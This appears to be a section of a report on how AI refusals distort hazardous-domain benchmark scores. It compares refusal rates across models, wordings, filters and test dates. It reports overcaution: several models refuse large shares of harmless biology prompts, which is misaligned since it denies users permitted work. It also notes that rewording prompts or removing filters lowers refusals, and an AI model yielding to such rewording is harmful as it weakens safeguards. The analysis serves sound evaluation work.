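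Reply length also changed the results. When DeLeeuw limited replies to 80 tokens, neither Gemma 2 nor the newer Gemma 4 refused anything, although Gemma 4 had refused 65 of the 75 prompts in another run. An evaluator who shortens replies to save money could therefore record too few refusals.

DeLeeuw built the project alone in one weekend at a hackathon, mostly on a consumer graphics card. A software error mislabelled 29 of Gemma 2's 75 replies as refusals until DeLeeuw corrected the labels. The explicit prompts were new, not rewordings of the first set, so the difference between the two sets can't be attributed to phrasing alone. The results are best treated as a warning about test settings. They don't measure scores, because the audit did not check whether the answers were correct.

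### How many points a change in wording could cost

Under the formula for score deflation, a wording that raises the refusal rate lowers the model's score by that increase multiplied by the accuracy the model would have had on the newly refused questions. The table shows the resulting drop for three measured changes, assuming the model would have answered either 40% or 90% of those questions correctly.

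| Difference in wording | Change in refusal rate | Points lost at 40% accuracy | Points lost at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention of authorisation (Campbell and colleagues) | 8.1 points | 3.2 | 7.3 |
| Context with the largest effect on Opus 5.5 (Saebo and colleagues) | 16.4 points | 6.6 | 14.8 |
| Request turned into a question about acceptability (*Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*) | 36 points | 14.4 | 32.4 |

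Only the change for Opus 5.5 comes from a hazardous-domain benchmark, and Saebo and colleagues measured it on a 50-task subset, so the figures in the table are a rough guide to scale, not forecasts. The same change in wording lowers a capable model's score by more than twice as many points as a weak model's, because the capable model answers more questions correctly to begin with.

Zhang and colleagues measured the 28-point effect of replacing one word only on prompts that the models had refused, so the effect across a whole benchmark would be smaller. If a model refused 20% of a benchmark's questions and new wording made it answer 28% of those, its overall refusal rate would fall by 5.6 points. Its score would rise by about 2 points if 40% of the new answers were correct, or about 5 points if 90% were.

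Even a small change in a model's refusal rate could reverse a close ranking. On BioSecBench-Function, Grok 4.6 led Opus 5 by 1.8 points when refusals counted as wrong. If Opus 5 would get half of its refused runs right, wording that lowered its refusal rate from 17% to just over 13% would tie the two models. A change of that size is plausible, since *RefusalBench* found that different system prompts changed Anthropic models' refusal rates by up to 6.7 points, and other companies' models' rates by much more.

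Few studies measure both refusal and correctness on the same reworded items. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) come close in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*. They measured how well agents could find flaws in 20 simple practice websites, then gave the same sites the web addresses of real organisations and recorded how often the agents refused. They multiplied the success rate by the share of attempts without a refusal to get a "utility" score.

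Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were about equally skilled, with success rates of roughly 85%. With the new addresses, Gemini refused 13% of the time and Opus 85%, which gave them utility scores of 74% and 13%. Three other models refused every attempt and scored zero. The change of address lowered Gemini's score by about 11 points and Opus's by more than 70. This calculation assumes the models would have done as well on the sites they refused as on the rest.

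Pan and colleagues varied the instructions given to models to change how often they declined factual questions, and checked whether this also changed accuracy. When a model answered the same question under two sets of instructions, its answers were both right or both wrong over 90% of the time. This supports treating accuracy as roughly fixed when only the instructions change. Rewording the question itself could affect accuracy more, because a vaguer term might make a biology question less alarming but also harder to answer.

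## Differences between model families and over time

The choice of model can affect refusals more than the wording of the question. In May 2026, *RefusalBench* gave 19 models the same 141 protein-design prompts, and their refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. A single model's refusal rate also changes over time, because developers adjust safeguards after release.

### Cautious models on harmless prompts

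The prompts form 47 sets of three, each applying the same task to a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and one from the most tightly controlled organisms and toxins. For example, the prompts in one set ask for a protein that binds to a human receptor, a tuberculosis protein and a bacterial toxin, respectively. Differences in refusal within a set should therefore reflect the biological risk rather than the kind of task. A separate group of 15 prompts has openly harmful aims, to check whether each model refuses clearly dangerous requests.

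Eight models refused at least 95% of the openly harmful prompts, but they differed greatly on the harmless ones.

| Model | Refused, openly harmful | Refused, harmless protein | Refused, highest-risk protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 3.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 3.8% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 32.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 32.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 33.3% | 100% |
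| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 57.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 76.6% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 91.5% | 95.3% |

RefusalBench doesn't grade the answers, so it can't show how much refusals lower scores. If every model would get 60% of the harmless tasks right if it never refused, refusals would lower Grok 4.20's score on them by about 2 points and Kimi K2.6's by 55. A test made up only of openly harmful requests would not distinguish the two models.

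Model families also differed in which tasks they refused most. For harmless human proteins, Anthropic's models refused 10% of requests to predict a protein's structure but 84% of requests to design an enzyme. Across all three risk levels, GPT-5.5 refused 97% of programming tasks and 57% of structure-prediction tasks. Refusals would therefore lower GPT-5.5's score more on a benchmark with many programming tasks than on one about protein structure, even if the model were equally good at both.

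### Country and company

RefusalBench found no sign that a developer's country predicts refusal. On the harmless prompts, the median refusal rate was 4.3% for American models and 1.5% for Chinese ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Rates varied more among the Chinese models than between the two groups. They ranged from 0.3% of all prompts for DeepSeek R1 to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6.

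This is weak evidence that country makes no difference. The comparison covered only six Chinese models, and the study included only one European model. The American models also differed from one another, since Anthropic's models and GPT-5.5 refused often while the rest seldom refused harmless prompts. The comparison could therefore have missed a moderate effect of country.

Refusal rates depended much more on which company made the model. Anthropic's models refused 43.8% of the harmless prompts, compared with 12.9% for the other companies' models, and all of the highest-risk prompts, compared with 25.2%. After adjusting for task and risk level, the odds of refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 6 to 78, because the estimate is based on only four Anthropic models.

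In RefusalBench, Anthropic's models refused more often than other companies' models when tested through Anthropic's API. Nearly all of these refusals cited safety policy in much the same words. The paper takes this as a sign that they came from the company's whole service, including its filters, and may reveal little about the models themselves. The study can't show how often the models would refuse without the filters.

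### BioTIER's two scores

BioTIER, SecureBio's set of 542 prompts, measures the share of 398 hazardous prompts that a model refuses and the share of 144 harmless prompts that it answers. A model that refuses everything scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models, giving each prompt ten times. Refusal rates on the hazardous prompts ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. Most of the harmless prompts it refused, such as questions about how pathogens evolve, were close to dangerous subjects.

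Even the strictest models answered some hazardous prompts. On one hazardous topic, which Marshall and colleagues do not name, 36 of the 52 models answered all 12 prompts, and Sonnet 4.6 answered half. A model might lose few points to refusals on a benchmark about that topic even if it refused nearly everything else.

Some models' refusal rates differ greatly between BioTIER and RefusalBench. GPT-5.5 refused 58% of RefusalBench's harmless prompts but at most about 2% of BioTIER's, although both tests took place in May. The most likely reason is that RefusalBench's prompts are requests for detailed protein-design plans, while many of BioTIER's harmless prompts are short questions about general biology. An evaluator therefore can't use a model's refusal rate on one test to correct its score on another.

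### Repeated tests of the same model

Marshall and colleagues repeated BioTIER on four models on 2 July 2026, using the same prompts and grading. SecureBio has since begun running the test regularly, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports two more large changes.

| Model | Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hazardous prompts refused | 45.5% (11 May) | 73.5% (2 July) |
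| GPT-5.5 | Hazardous prompts refused | 67.2% (11 May) | 52.3% (2 July) |
| Grok 4.20 | Hazardous prompts refused | 80.2% (12 May) | 68.0% (2 July) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Hazardous prompts refused | 94.9% (28 May) | 95.0% (2 July) |
| Grok 4.7 | Hazardous prompts refused | 88.5% (early October) | about 80% (early November) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Harmless prompts answered | 37.3% (29 October) | 56.7% (5 November) |

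The larger changes between May and July can't be due to chance. With ten attempts at each of 398 prompts, random variation would rarely move the score by more than about 2 points.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose from 46% to 74%, almost certainly because of a new or stricter filter. All of its refusals were model-level in May, but nearly all were API-level blocks by July. Its answers to harmless prompts hardly changed, so the extra refusals were mainly of hazardous requests, where they would most lower a hazardous-domain benchmark score. If Gemini refused another 28% of a benchmark's questions and would have got 60% of those right, its all-attempts score would fall by about 17 points.

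SecureBio also traces the changes in Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 to API-level blocks. Opus 5.5 went from answering 37.3% of the 144 harmless prompts to answering 56.7% in a week. It still refused about 99% of the hazardous prompts. Anthropic wrote in November that it had continued to reduce its filters' false alarms since releasing Fable 5.1, whose safeguards resemble those of Opus 5.5.

On a benchmark of ordinary biology questions, this change could look like a large gain in knowledge. If Opus 5.5 answered the questions as often as it answered BioTIER's harmless prompts on each date, and got 80% of those answers right, its all-attempts score would rise from about 30% to 45% in one week. On a benchmark that resembled BioTIER's hazardous prompts, the score would be close to zero on both dates.

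These changes can also distort comparisons between successive models. GPT-5.4 refused 73.3% of the hazardous prompts in April, six points more than GPT-5.5 did in May. GPT-5.5's rate then fell 15 points in seven weeks. OpenAI might have adjusted GPT-5.4's safeguards over the same period, so the April result can't show how the two models compared in July.

### Grok 4.6 after its safeguards changed

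Grok 4.6 refused almost nothing on BioSecBench-Function. LatchBio later tested an updated version on BioSecBench-Refusal, which contains both routine tasks and disguised hazardous ones. In every agent program LatchBio tried, the new version refused more than half of the hazardous tasks and answered more than half of the routine ones. No other model that LatchBio tested did both.

LatchBio calls this a significant improvement over earlier versions of Grok 4.6, but it gives no exact rates. A model could pass the 50% mark while refusing almost half of the routine research tasks. LatchBio also reports no mistaken refusals on its other biology benchmarks, where Grok 4.6 still scored near the top.

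The earlier results for Grok 4.6 are still good evidence of what that version could do. It refused so little that its score of 44.1% on BioSecBench-Function was almost the same as its full-answer score. But those results no longer show how often a user will get a refusal, because the name Grok 4.6 now refers to a version with different safeguards.

An evaluator could also use the old version in place of a variant with safeguards off, by running BioSecBench-Function on the new version and subtracting its all-attempts score from the old version's 44.1%. However, LatchBio describes the new version as a different checkpoint, so xAI may have changed more than the safeguards.

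### Filters and open-weight models

Nearly all of the updated Grok 4.6's refusals came from the model itself rather than from a filter. LatchBio found that refusals from the other models it had tested came overwhelmingly from filters, as they did for OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models on BioSecBench-Function. But a provider's approach can change. Within two months, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusals by the model itself to blocks, and API-level blocks caused the recent change in xAI's Grok 4.7.

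The testing company Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index on 1 December that separates API-level blocks from model-level refusals (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). The index combines five sets of tests and rewards models for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, so its results are a poor guide to refusals on tests such as VCT, whose questions could serve good or bad purposes.

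Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, filters included, and runs open-weight models on local computers without filters. This reflects what a determined user could do, because a provider's filter runs on the provider's servers, and someone who downloads a model can bypass them. That user encounters only the refusals the model learned in training.

Open-weight models also refused less than the most cautious closed models on BioTIER. Among the open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B refused the most, at 47.1% of the hazardous prompts. On RefusalBench, the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.2 refused almost nothing, even when the aim was openly harmful.

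Kimi K2.6 is the clearest exception, since it is open-weight but had the highest refusal rate on RefusalBench. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, also open-weight, is a partial exception. It refused 89% of the openly harmful prompts but only 7% of those about the highest-risk proteins, so it was evidently trained to recognise obvious danger.

Kimi K2.6's result on RefusalBench may not show how the model behaves on a user's own computer. RefusalBench tested models through online services, and a company that hosts an open-weight model can add its own filter. On BioTIER a few weeks later, Kimi K2.6 refused fewer than 30% of the hazardous prompts and almost none of the harmless ones. The hosting service, the protein-design tasks or an update could explain the difference. Running both tests on one downloaded copy would rule out the hosting service and an update as explanations.

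### Do more capable models refuse more?

In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured refusal and capability together. They gave 32 models 631 prompts asking for toxin-like proteins, then used software to predict whether each answer was a plausible protein and whether it resembled a toxin. An attempt succeeded only if the model answered and the result passed both checks. The researchers did not make or test any of the proteins.

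The published success rate counts a refusal as a failure, so it is an all-attempts score. Dividing it by the share of prompts the model answered gives the answered-only score in the last column.

| Model | Refused | All-attempts score | Answered-only score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.7% | 50.7% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 31.2% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0% | 24.4% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.3% | 24.1% | 42% |
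| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 0% | No answers |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0% | 0.0% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3 have almost the same all-attempts score, but GPT-5.2 succeeded far more often when it answered. Ministral-3-8B and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. Ministral-3-8B tried every prompt and failed, but Claude Opus 4.6 refused them all, so its ability is unknown.

Across all 32 models, refusal rate had almost no correlation with the all-attempts score (−0.05), but five of them refused more than 90% of the prompts and therefore scored close to zero. Among the other 27, models that refused more tended to score higher (a correlation of +0.47), even though each refusal lowers the score. This supports the idea that more capable models refuse more.

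However, there are large exceptions. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest success rate and refused only 6.7% of the prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 98.3%, but its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused 5.2%. Small models can also be very cautious. DeLeeuw found that Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Phi-3-mini flagged 83% to 87% of harmless biology prompts as hazardous.

BioTIER found similarly mixed refusal rates. Google's Gemini 2.5 models refused roughly 9% to 12% of the hazardous prompts, while its first Gemini 3 models refused 45% to 54%. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1%, far less than the larger Claude models of its generation. But OpenAI's GPT-5 nano refused 59.6%, more than the 46.9% refused by the larger GPT-5 mini.

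Developers' decisions probably explain much of the link. Marshall and colleagues attribute the gap between Anthropic's models to the stronger protections the company gives its most capable ones. If other developers do the same, refusals will lower scores most for the models whose dangerous skills most need measuring, and comparisons of all-attempts scores will understate those models' lead.

### What a score needs to record

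Anyone who publishes a score needs to identify the exact version of the model, because "Grok 4.6" now refers to at least two versions that refuse at different rates. The developer's checkpoint label, if there is one, would distinguish them.

Evaluators should also report whether they used the developer's own API, another company's service or a downloaded copy of the model. Each can have different filters, and evaluators should state whether any were turned off and whether a fallback model could answer. Without this information, a reader can't tell whether Kimi K2.6's refusals on RefusalBench came from the model or from the service hosting it.

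On BioSecBench-Function, Opus 5 refused almost twice as often in Claude Code as in Mini-SWE-Agent, so evaluators need to report which agent program and version they used for agent tasks.

Evaluators need to report the day of the test, since the publication date may be months later. Marshall and colleagues give it for every model, and their first runs stretched from 6 April to 24 June. The month alone can be too vague, since Opus 5.5 changed within a week. If a test lasts several weeks, the evaluator can repeat a few of the first questions at the end to check whether the safeguards have changed.
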